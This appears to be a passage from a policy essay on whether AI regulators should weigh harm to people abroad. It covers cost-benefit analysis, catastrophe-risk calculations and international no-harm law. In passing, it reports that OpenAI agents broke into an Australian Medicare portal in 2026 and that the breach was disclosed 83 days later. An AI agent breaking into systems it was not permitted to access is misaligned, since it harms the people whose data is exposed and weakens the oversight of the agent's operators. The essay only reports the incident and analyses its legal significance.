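A country may decide to make sacrifices for people elsewhere, as it does when it gives foreign aid, but defenders of the domestic count think elected leaders and their diplomats should make such decisions openly. Seven economists, including Gayer and Viscusi, took this position in a 2016 letter to a National Academies committee, published as *Should the Federal Regulatory Agencies Report Benefits to Americans ...?* (Fraas and Lutter, 2016). They called it "irregular at best" for an agency to impose large costs on Americans because foreigners would benefit, and thought an agency acting out of altruism should say so. They still wanted negotiators to use the global figure to judge whether each country was doing enough under the Paris climate agreement.

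Gayer and Viscusi suggest that if the United States cuts emissions on its own, other countries may relax their efforts. Likewise, if a regulator had already restricted a model to protect people abroad, its country's diplomats would have less to offer in return for similar restrictions elsewhere.

The letter also appeals to people's right to know how rules affect them, and some signatories have used that principle to argue against weak regulation too. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026), Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi criticise the EPA for a January 2026 rule on gas turbines that put no monetary value on health benefits. A regulator that leaves out deaths abroad because it works for Americans still has to count American deaths.

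Diplomacy has done little so far to fill the gap on AI. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that many AI risks are international and that countries should cooperate on them, but their declaration created no binding duties. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but thinks that conflicting interests and high stakes will hold back wider agreement. Nagel thought there was a general reason for such reluctance, which is that prosperous countries want more global governance but not the obligations to foreigners that might come with it.

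Even close allies lack a working arrangement. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and no agreement between Australia and the United States made it act sooner. One can still argue that the governments should negotiate one, but until they do, leaving the matter to diplomats means that in most cases nobody with power over the developer considers the foreign victims.

Diplomats also need estimates of foreign harm to bargain over it, and the regulator may be the only public body with enough information to produce them. The argument is about who should decide, so it does not apply to a regulator whose legislature has told it to count the welfare of people abroad.

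### What foreigners want, and whom they can hold to account

Gayer and Viscusi explain that an analyst who gives someone standing must include that person's own willingness to pay. An American official has some idea of what Americans will pay to avoid a risk, but may know very little about a patient in India who would accept a higher risk of misuse to get a diagnostic model a month earlier. If the official guesses wrong and delays the model, the patient cannot vote against anyone responsible. Counting foreigners could therefore mean making decisions for them without asking them.

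This objection is serious where people might reasonably disagree about a trade-off, but weak where a model could help someone start a pandemic, because an official does not need a survey to know that people in Jakarta want to avoid one. Uncertainty about a loss also does not justify valuing it at zero, since zero is itself an estimate and usually less accurate than a rough guess.

Regulators already count future generations, who can neither vote nor answer surveys, although they discount benefits that arrive later. Gayer and Viscusi see a direct parallel between future generations and foreigners, and object to giving either group full standing. But discounting suggests a partial weight for foreigners.

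The lack of accountability results partly from how legislatures write laws. Under the US Clean Air Act, a foreign country endangered by American pollution can send representatives to the relevant public hearings if it gives the United States essentially the same rights. An AI law could offer affected governments a similar hearing. This would give the regulator better information, though it would not give those governments' citizens a vote and would do little for people whose own government ignores them.

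### The cost of acting alone

Governments are probably most persuaded by the objection that rival countries will not weigh risks to foreigners too. If one country makes its developers pay for the safety of people everywhere, companies elsewhere can sell cheaper or less restricted models. Investment may move abroad, and foreigners may end up using a more dangerous product. The seven economists wanted climate analyses to estimate this "leakage" of economic activity and emissions to other countries. Lancieri describes a similar problem in AI, where governments use their rules to promote national interests and companies exploit the differences between those rules.

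How much this matters depends on how many users would switch. If everyone has standing and nobody switches to a rival, the benefits of the hypothetical rule are four times its costs. Leakage would have to wipe out three quarters of the benefits before the rule failed, or somewhat less if the country also lost jobs and investment. That could happen if a rival offered an equally capable model for free, but it is less likely if the safeguard costs little or rivals are far behind. An analyst can estimate leakage and subtract it from the benefits. A regulator who cared equally about everyone would want to do so, because a rule doesn't help people if it drives them to a more dangerous model.

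A safeguard costs the developer the same whether the person it saves lives at home or abroad, so the competitive handicap applies in both cases. Governments do not usually stop protecting their own people because rivals protect theirs less. The cost of lost business belongs in the calculation for both groups, but also using it as a reason to give foreign deaths no weight counts it twice.

*Social cost of carbon: global duty* (Guivarch, Méjean and colleagues, 2016), a reply by four economists to *Social cost of carbon: Domestic duty* (Fraas, Dudley and colleagues, 2016), makes a broader criticism. It compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If every country counted only its own climate damage, each would cut emissions too little and all would suffer. The comparison fits an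 AI-enabled pandemic fairly well. It fits badly when a country's developers cause harm that falls only on foreigners, because that country loses nothing when every government looks after itself.

### What defenders of the view concede

An analysis that counts only domestic welfare should still include events abroad that affect the country or its citizens. In a report criticising a US transport agency's domestic estimate of carbon damage, the economist Maximilian Auffhammer lists effects that such estimates tend to miss, including losses to American-owned businesses overseas, disruption of trade and threats to national security. He adds that the agency's estimate left out American soldiers and other citizens living abroad. A careful domestic analysis of an AI model would have to include all of these, so its result could be quite different from a count of harm inside the country's borders.

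Gayer and Viscusi would also count foreigners indirectly, through Americans' concern for them. They infer that this concern would justify only a fraction of full weight, because people spend much more on themselves than they give to charity. The hypothetical rule would still pass if each death abroad counted for at least one sixth as much as a death at home, because the 180 foreign deaths would then add at least $300 million to the $200 million of domestic benefits. Gayer and Viscusi say that nobody yet has a sound empirical basis for choosing the fraction, and call for research to find one.

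Some defenders also want agencies to publish foreign effects, which White House guidance from 2003 already allowed them to report separately. John Graham, who signed the 2016 letter and once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, now expects future guidance to require separate national and global estimates for climate rules. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (2026), Graham and Noe say policymakers could then decide how much weight to give each. They also see some use in publishing global benefits, because it may encourage other countries to consider how their rules affect Americans.

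Among philosophers, Nagel says that states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others, and Miller accepts that everyone's basic human rights create obligations across borders. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a regulator that gives no weight to deaths abroad. The domestic-welfare view is easier to defend when the foreign losses are small or purely financial. If thieves used an American model to empty mobile money accounts in Kenya, and no losses reached the United States, many of the view's defenders would leave the matter to the Kenyan authorities.

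## The case that national self-interest is enough

A regulator that counts only its own citizens can still have reason to be strict. An engineered pandemic that killed billions would kill many Americans, so an American regulator could justify expensive precautions without counting deaths elsewhere. Those precautions would also protect people abroad. On the self-interest view, whether regulators count harm to foreigners therefore matters much less than it seems, at least for the worst risks.

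The most detailed calculation in support comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists, who give great moral importance to the distant future, often want to prevent catastrophes for the sake of people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley looked for an argument that voters without that concern could accept. They concluded that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of American lives already justifies spending far more on prevention than the United States does. They call saving foreign lives morally important and an additional reason to act, but their main calculation leaves those lives out.

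### The calculation step by step

One estimate of the risk of global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, considers three causes. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade.

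The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans die at the same rate as everyone else, each has a 1.03% chance of dying this way in the next decade, or about 1% after allowing for people who die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley call this about 10 times the risk of dying in a car accident, although it is closer to 8 times based on the road deaths they cite.

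Ord's figure for AI covers existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover might do that without killing 5 billion people, so the figure may overstate the chance of that many deaths. But he published it in 2020, when he gave human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by 2120. AI has advanced much faster than that suggests, so more of the risk may fall in this decade than an even spread implies.

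The next step is to estimate the cost of a package of precautions. Ten years of the biodefence programme in the Biden administration's 2023 budget would cost $176.4 billion, and a national network to detect new pathogens in wastewater and waterways would cost $122.4 billion. Nuclear measures would cost up to $10 billion, AI safety and governance another $10 billion, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention $0.8 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, and the calculation allows for $400 billion.

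Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 181,500 expected deaths prevented in a population of 330 million. They value each prevented death at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses for the value of a statistical life, and get $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

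The arithmetic is correct, and the rounding slightly understates the benefit. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth about $517 billion even without counting later generations. The same cut in risk would prevent about 5 million expected deaths worldwide, so the package passes a cost-benefit test that leaves out more than 96% of the lives it would save.

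### How thin the margin is

The ratio of benefits to costs is only 1.6 ($646 billion to $400 billion). Government programmes often cost more and achieve less than planned, so a finance ministry might reasonably want a wider margin. The table shows how the ratio changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Benefit to Americans | Ratio to $400 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | $646 billion | 1.6 |
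| Only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points instead of 0.1 | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, lives valued at $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley reply that they made the main calculation pessimistic on purpose. The margin is ample if the cut in risk is 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, and a life is valued at $11.8 million, the department's central figure.

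But how much the package would cut risk is a judgement that nobody can check. Ord's estimates make it plausible that there is enough risk to remove, but they aren't used in the final calculation. The judgement comes from imagining many worlds like ours and concluding that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. A sceptic who thinks it would do so in 1 in 2,000 can accept the rest of the argument and still reject the package.

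They have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, which make up about 94% of the itemised cost. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures would cost about $30 billion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

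### From public spending to AI rules

AI accounts for only $10 billion of the package. With the same cautious values, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The hypothetical rule discussed earlier, which costs developers $500 million, would need to lower it by only about 1 in 1.3 million. Such low thresholds are a weakness of the argument as well as a strength, because an official can hardly tell a reduction of 1 in a million from none. Almost any rule that someone linked to extinction could pass a cost-benefit test.

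Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. Jones then models how far spending could reduce the risk. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even though he gave no weight to future generations. It was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

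All this concerns spending on prevention, but regulators more often have to decide whether to delay or restrict a product that people want, and self-interest can then favour taking the risk. In slides on an earlier model, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who care little about risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, but even they would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates, because for each person dying from AI is no different from dying of cancer. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society as a whole would accept a much lower risk, at most 0.28% in one scenario where the danger comes all at once when AI takes over.

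A country that took Jones's gamble would be taking it for everyone. Its own people might get the cures first, while people in poorer countries waited years or never got them, but the chance of extinction would be the same everywhere. The self-interest view protects foreigners strongly only if the country hosting the developers is cautious about its own survival. There are signs that it may not be. The economist Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, thinks nobody is slowing AI development, because its economic value is too high.

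### How foreign harm returns home

Countries have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that starts elsewhere if it could spread to them. Covid-19 first spread in China, and more than 1.2 million Americans have died of it. If an AI model helped someone start an outbreak in Lagos, even an analysis that counted only harm to Americans would include the American deaths.

Harm abroad can also reach a country through financial ties. An attack that shut down a large European bank would quickly cause losses in New York. Disasters can also weaken foreign governments and drive people to leave. *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (Dana 2010), a study by a Northwestern University law professor, cites earlier work that treats instability and migration as costs to the United States of climate damage abroad.

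The threat of retaliation can also give a regulator a self-interested reason to protect foreigners. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI faced possible prosecution in Australia, and American companies faced the prospect of stricter laws there. A regulator that cared only about American business would have had a reason to prevent the breach, or at least to make OpenAI report it sooner. A government may also count foreigners' losses in the hope that other governments will do the same for its citizens, though they may not.

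The strength of these routes depends on who gets hurt. Australia, a rich ally with a valuable market, can make trouble for a foreign company in ways that Malawi mostly can't. In the hypothetical rule, which would prevent 20 deaths at home and 180 abroad, each foreign death would have to cause about $1.7 million of losses in the regulator's own country for the benefits to match the cost. That might happen if the victims were bankers in Frankfurt, but is hard to imagine if they were farmers in a country that trades little with the United States.

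### Counting citizens' concern for others

Citizens may also care about foreigners who can do nothing for them, and Gayer and Viscusi would count that concern as a domestic benefit. Shulman and Thornley call what citizens would pay because of such concerns their altruistic willingness to pay. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a real loss when their moral commitments are violated, including commitments to foreigners.

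American agencies have used the method before. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access for disabled people, it noted that the rules would be worthwhile if people who don't use wheelchairs would each pay pennies to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley apply the idea mainly to refuges that would help humanity recover from a disaster. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

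One objection to counting Americans' concern for foreigners' safety is that it counts the same benefit twice, once for the person saved and again for the person who is glad about it. Dana answers that a domestic analysis leaves out foreigners' own valuations, so it counts the benefit only once. A related difficulty, which is harder to dismiss, is that someone who cares about people in Chennai presumably also cares if a safety rule delays a useful medical tool there. An analyst who counts Americans' concern for foreigners' safety should also count their concern for what foreigners lose.

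To find out how Americans value foreign lives, Dana surveyed 680 members of an internet panel. About 400 of them read that a heat wave would probably kill several thousand residents of a city unless a reputable charity could raise the rest of the money to move them. The city was in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America, and each person saw only one version. The others read about a historic city that a flood would destroy after everyone had left. Everyone chose one of seven ranges for how much they would give, from less than $1 to more than $5,000, which Dana coded as 1 to 7.

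The American city received the highest average in both surveys, but the gaps were modest. In every version, at least 65% of respondents would give $1 or more. In the heat-wave survey, only the Latin American city had a statistically significantly lower average than the American one, by 0.77 points. In the flood survey, the Asian and North African cities scored 0.41 and 0.48 points lower, while the European city did not differ significantly. Dana concludes that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly equally, and that a value of zero for foreign lives is untenable.

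The second conclusion is much safer than the first. Each version had only 66 to 85 respondents, too few to detect moderate differences reliably, and almost 90% of the sample was white. The steps on the scale are also very unequal. A 2 stands for a gift of $1 to $10 and a 3 for about $10 to $50, so a gap of less than one point can represent a several-fold difference in money. People also often promise more in surveys than they would pay. Dana hoped to cancel that out by comparing answers across cities, which works only if people exaggerate equally for each city.

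Dana also gives two estimates that put less weight on foreign lives. On a reading he calls crude, the survey suggests that Americans value an American life at no more than 50 times a foreign one. An estimate from foreign aid spending puts a foreign life at one eighth of an American one. Both figures are below the one-sixth weight that the hypothetical rule needs to pass.

For a global catastrophe, even a small weight on foreign lives makes a large difference, because about 26 foreigners would die for every American. The benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package would rise from $646 billion to about $2.8 trillion if a foreign death counted one eighth as much as an American death, and to about $985 billion if it counted one fiftieth as much. These figures assume that concern grows in proportion to the number of deaths, an assumption that surveys often don't support.

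A deeper worry is that foreigners whom Americans like would get more protection than others. Dana's respondents gave significantly more to save Europeans from the heat than to save Latin Americans. He finds it troubling that an official analysis might reproduce such preferences, but points out that the usual practice values all foreigners at zero.

### Governments neglect their own people too

If self-interest were enough, governments would presumably already spend heavily to prevent catastrophes, and they don't. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, uses asteroids as a test. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of the larger asteroids near Earth by 2020, but at first provided little money. Chevalier estimates that the United States later spent about $3 billion on a programme that halved the risk, preventing roughly 4,000 expected American deaths over ten years.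 That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses.

One explanation is that voters struggle to judge very small risks. Another is that no country can keep the benefits to itself, so each has reason to let others pay. Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, and notes that the 2026 budgets preserved asteroid defence but cut spending on AI risk. But in 2022 Congress gave asteroid defence $55 million more than NASA had asked for, as Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) reported.

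Defenders of the self-interest view can answer that they are describing what governments should do. Shulman and Thornley blame the neglect on a lack of incentives, since anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives only a small share of the benefit, but they think committed campaigners can overcome this. The objection is also at least as much a problem for rival views, because a government that won't protect its own voters from a remote danger is unlikely to protect people who can't vote.

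Free-riding is a more specific problem for self-interest. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, although it would save about 5 million expected lives worldwide. They suggest that countries could share the cost. Until countries agree to do so, a regulator that follows national self-interest will forgo some precautions that are worth their cost to the world as a whole.

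### Harm that stays abroad

The self-interest view gives regulators little reason to prevent exported harm, such as thefts from mobile money accounts in Kenya. Concern among Americans might justify a cheap safeguard, but most Americans will never hear about the thefts, and a safeguard that only Kenyans need may never get built.

National self-interest can even give a regulator reason to move danger abroad. Suppose a developer wants to try a risky new agent on a million real users before a wider launch, and any accident would stay within the country where the trial took place. A US regulator that counted only harm to Americans would have good reason to allow the trial in Kenya and forbid it in California.

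## The case from the duty not to harm other countries

The no-harm view holds that a country may favour its own people when it gives help, but may not impose serious risks on outsiders without their consent. Funding schools in Ohio instead of Nairobi denies Kenyans some help, while moving a dangerous AI trial to Kenya to spare California the risk puts Kenyans in danger. Many people who think a government should put its own citizens first would still object to moving the trial.

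In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge separates negative duties, which forbid people to harm others unduly, from positive duties to help or protect them. He holds that positive duties are stronger towards family and compatriots than towards strangers, but that negative duties have the same force whoever the victim is. For example, a driver must take as much care to avoid hitting a foreign tourist as a neighbour.

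Pogge uses the distinction mainly to argue that rich countries harm the world's poor by upholding unfair economic rules. His critics reply that what he calls harm is only a failure to help. The earlier objection also applies to AI, since a company creates the danger and the regulator only fails to stop it. Pogge ranks the duty to protect unrelated foreigners from other people's wrongdoing below the same duty to relatives and compatriots. If a regulator owes foreigners only that kind of protection, his argument gives it little reason to weigh the risks they bear.

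In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, a territorial dispute between the United States and the Netherlands, the Swiss jurist Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive authority over its territory brings with it a duty to protect the rights of other states there. Kenya, for example, cannot send inspectors into a San Francisco AI company or order it to delay a release, because the United States would treat that as a violation of its sovereignty. A state that keeps everyone else from dealing with a danger on its territory bears some responsibility when that danger spreads abroad.

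### When imposing a risk is a wrong

Most decisions about AI involve only a chance of harm. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. Someone who lights a gas stove also exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of death without asking them, but wrongs nobody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a risk must be for imposing it not to violate a person's rights, and found no obvious threshold.

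Requiring everyone's consent would not work, since somebody among 8 billion people would always refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more practical test, in which everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to danger by others. That right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all get to use the roads. AI meets this test only in part. Kenyans gain from American models, but Kenya has no frontier developer that exposes Americans to a similar danger, and Kenyans have no say in how much risk they bear.

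How widely a risk is spread also matters. The hypothetical rule discussed earlier would prevent 180 expected deaths abroad. Spread over the nearly 8 billion people outside the United States, that is a risk of about 1 in 44 million each. Each person has little more to complain about than the stove owner's neighbour, yet without the rule about 180 of them will die. Philosophers disagree about whether to consider each person's risk or the total, and the no-harm view is weakest when a danger is spread this thinly. It is much stronger when the danger is concentrated, as in the Kenyan trial, or catastrophic. A 0.1% chance of an event that kills 5 billion people exposes everyone on Earth to a risk of roughly 1 in 1,600.

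The duty not to harm also gives regulators reasons to be strict but few reasons to be lenient, even where leniency would save more foreign lives. A regulator that delays a model leaves a hospital in Chennai without a useful tool, but under Pogge's distinction this is usually a failure to help rather than a harm.

### Smoke, mines and hazardous activities

International law has its own version of the duty, the no-harm rule, which began with a dispute between the United States and Canada. In the 1920s and 1930s, a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The two governments' arbitration agreement, reproduced in *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* (1941), required the tribunal to apply American as well as international law and committed both governments to carrying out the result. In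 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage since 1932, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set controls on future emissions.

Trail Smelter is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage, and the tribunal relied heavily on disputes between American states. It also limited the rule to cases "of serious consequence" in which "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Nobody can offer proof comparable to the Washington farmers' dead crops for a pandemic that has not happened.

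The Corfu Channel case arose in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, never established who had laid the mines. But because Albania watched the channel closely, the judges concluded in 1949 that it must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. They based this on every state's general duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

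The Corfu Channel principle is broader than the one in Trail Smelter because it isn't limited to fumes, but it covers only what a state knows about. If the US government had known in June 2026 that an OpenAI agent was breaking into an Australian portal and had said nothing, Australia could have cited the case. But even OpenAI seems to have found the breach only later.

The most detailed statement of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a group of lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. The harm may be to people, property or the environment, and the countries need not share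 a border.

An activity must have either a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm to meet the threshold. The International Law Commission (2001) explains that "significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The articles therefore do not cover a small chance of modest harm, but they could cover a small chance of an AI-enabled pandemic.

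Under the articles, a state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but the test is what a properly informed observer would have known, not what officials or the company believed. The state must also keep looking for activities that might be dangerous. The commission decided against listing hazardous activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

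The affected state has a right to be consulted but cannot veto the activity. Under Article 10, the two governments must balance their interests, including the activity's benefits to the state where it takes place. The law is weaker than the moral claim because it allows a state that has taken proper care to impose some risk on people who object.

The articles matter as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The articles are not themselves a treaty, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* web page lists no treaty based on them. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), which does not commit governments to anything.

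### What proper care involves

The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges unanimously found that customary law obliges states to use "all means at their disposal" to stop activities within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment. A state breaches this duty only if it fails to take the measures within its power.

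According to the court, a careful state has laws on the dangerous activity, officials to administer them and enough vigilance to make them work. It assesses risks in advance, and it notifies and consults other states when a planned activity could seriously harm them. It also follows relevant international standards, including some that are not binding.

The court described several things that raise the standard of care:

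- **Probability and severity.** The likelier and graver the possible harm, the more a state must do.
- **Scientific knowledge.** Strong evidence of danger makes the duty more demanding, and a state must actively look for such evidence.
- **Capability.** A rich state with experts and strong institutions must do more than a poor one.
- **Available technology.** If a readily available technology would reduce the risk, a state should normally use it, although cost matters.

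If the rule covers AI, these factors put the heaviest burden on the United States, which has most of the frontier developers and much of the expertise. It would also struggle to claim that it had no warning, because both it and China signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Testing a model's safeguards in Swahili is feasible and costs little, so a government that never considered requiring it would have trouble claiming to have used all the means at its disposal.

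The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the science is settled. Researchers still disagree about the worst dangers of AI, and no institution has the authority on AI that the UN's climate panel has on warming. But the court also held that states may not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks" while they wait for certainty. A government would therefore have to investigate a credible warning about a model even if most experts doubted it.

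### The human rights route

The no-harm rule is a duty that states owe each other. Human rights law gives claims to individuals, so it could help a Kenyan whose own government took no interest in the case. But human rights treaties usually protect only people within a state's jurisdiction, and lawyers disagree about when that includes someone abroad.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says in its General Comment 36 that the right to life requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The Committee adds that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies, and it extends the duty to activities on a state's territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people elsewhere. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American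 Court of Human Rights similarly concluded that when a dangerous activity violates the rights of people abroad, those people come within the jurisdiction of the state where it takes place, because that state has control over the activity.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected that approach in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had sued 33 governments over climate change. The court accepted that each state controls emissions from its own territory and that those emissions affect people elsewhere. But it held that these effects did not bring the applicants within the jurisdiction of the 32 other states, because otherwise a government could owe duties to almost anyone in the world. It also dismissed the claim against Portugal, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. On the same day the court ruled for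 an association of older Swiss women that had sued Switzerland over its climate policy. So a government's inaction could violate the rights of people at home, though people abroad could not bring a claim about it.

The European judges' worry about how many people could sue applies to AI too, since a widely used model can affect people in every country at once. But that worry doesn't show that the harm to any one person is less serious. In 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that human rights treaties can apply when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but said it did not need to decide when that happens.

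Even the broad view would not cover most frontier developers, which are in the United States and China. The United States has ratified the Covenant but has long maintained that it protects only people on American territory. It has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court interprets. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

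Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life, rather than starting from the no-harm rule. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

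Their first premise is that AI has an unknown but nonzero chance of causing human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a different survey, since this one covered whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. The mistake doesn't matter much, because the argument depends only on the threat being credible. The hacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 came nowhere near causing extinction, but they made loss of control a less speculative danger than it was when the article appeared.

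The next premise is that precaution is a general principle of international law that covers dangerous technology as well as pollution. It appears in many environmental treaties, and Druzin and colleagues show that courts and treaties have also applied it to food, medicines and chemicals. They acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and that an appeal body had earlier doubted its status outside environmental law.

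The climate opinion supports them only in part. The court called precaution a guiding principle that helps to interpret other rules and helps states decide how much care a duty requires. Precaution can make a duty to prevent AI harm more demanding if a state already has one, but it probably can't create that duty.

Druzin and colleagues' argument also depends on the precautionary principle requiring states to act, not just permitting them to. They acknowledge that the principle's meaning is unclear and that some lawyers read it only as a justification for states that choose to regulate. Their best authority for reading it as a requirement is a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which judges of the law of the sea tribunal held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible risks. But that opinion concerned states that sponsor mining companies and have treaty duties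 to supervise them.

They go further and suggest that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm. No developer fully understands its models, so this would ban nearly all of them. They concede that a general rule requiring companies to prove their products safe does not yet have enough international support.

Critics of regulation say that the benefits of AI are certain, whereas extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the main statements of the precautionary principle call for "cost-effective" measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reach a safety goal, not showing that the goal passes a cost-benefit test. They add that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer to someone who wants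 no regulation at all, but it doesn't establish how much safety to demand or what to do if delay would also cause many deaths.

The last premise is that the right to life obliges states to prevent grave but uncertain threats, including those that private companies create. Druzin and colleagues cite European rulings about a rubbish tip, a reservoir and mudslides, which required governments to regulate dangerous activities and protect people living nearby. These were familiar hazards that threatened people inside the country, so they differ considerably from a technology that might one day escape human control.

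The article also cites a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. The case therefore helps less than it seems to, because a government could also say there was still time to protect people from an AI danger it expected in the 2030s.

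Druzin and colleagues make a reasonable case that a state must protect its own residents from a grave AI danger that its officials can foresee. That duty might be enough for extinction, because rules that keep Americans alive would protect everyone else too. To show that a state owes the same duty to people abroad, they rely mainly on the Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court, but the European ruling in *Duarte Agostinho* supports the opposite view. Their argument is therefore weakest when the harm falls only on foreigners, which is when foreigners most need it.

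### Whether the no-harm rule covers AI

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission explains that the harm must follow from the activity's physical nature, not from an "intervening policy decision". For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses it in a war.

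This limit would probably exclude thefts from mobile money accounts and the breach of the Medicare portal. An engineered pandemic is harder to classify, because a virus kills by physical means but someone has to decide to make and release it. A terrorist's crime is not quite a "policy decision", so a lawyer could argue that the articles cover it. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's equipment on its own, no human decision would come between the activity and the harm, but software does not injure people the way fumes or explosives do.

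The commission adopted the limit to keep its subject manageable, mainly by excluding harm from monetary and economic policies. It did not decide that states may freely allow other kinds of harm. The climate opinion does not settle the matter either, because it dealt only with the environment. According to the opinion, though, the environmental duty derives from a more general no-harm principle in Corfu Channel, a case about warships and mines.

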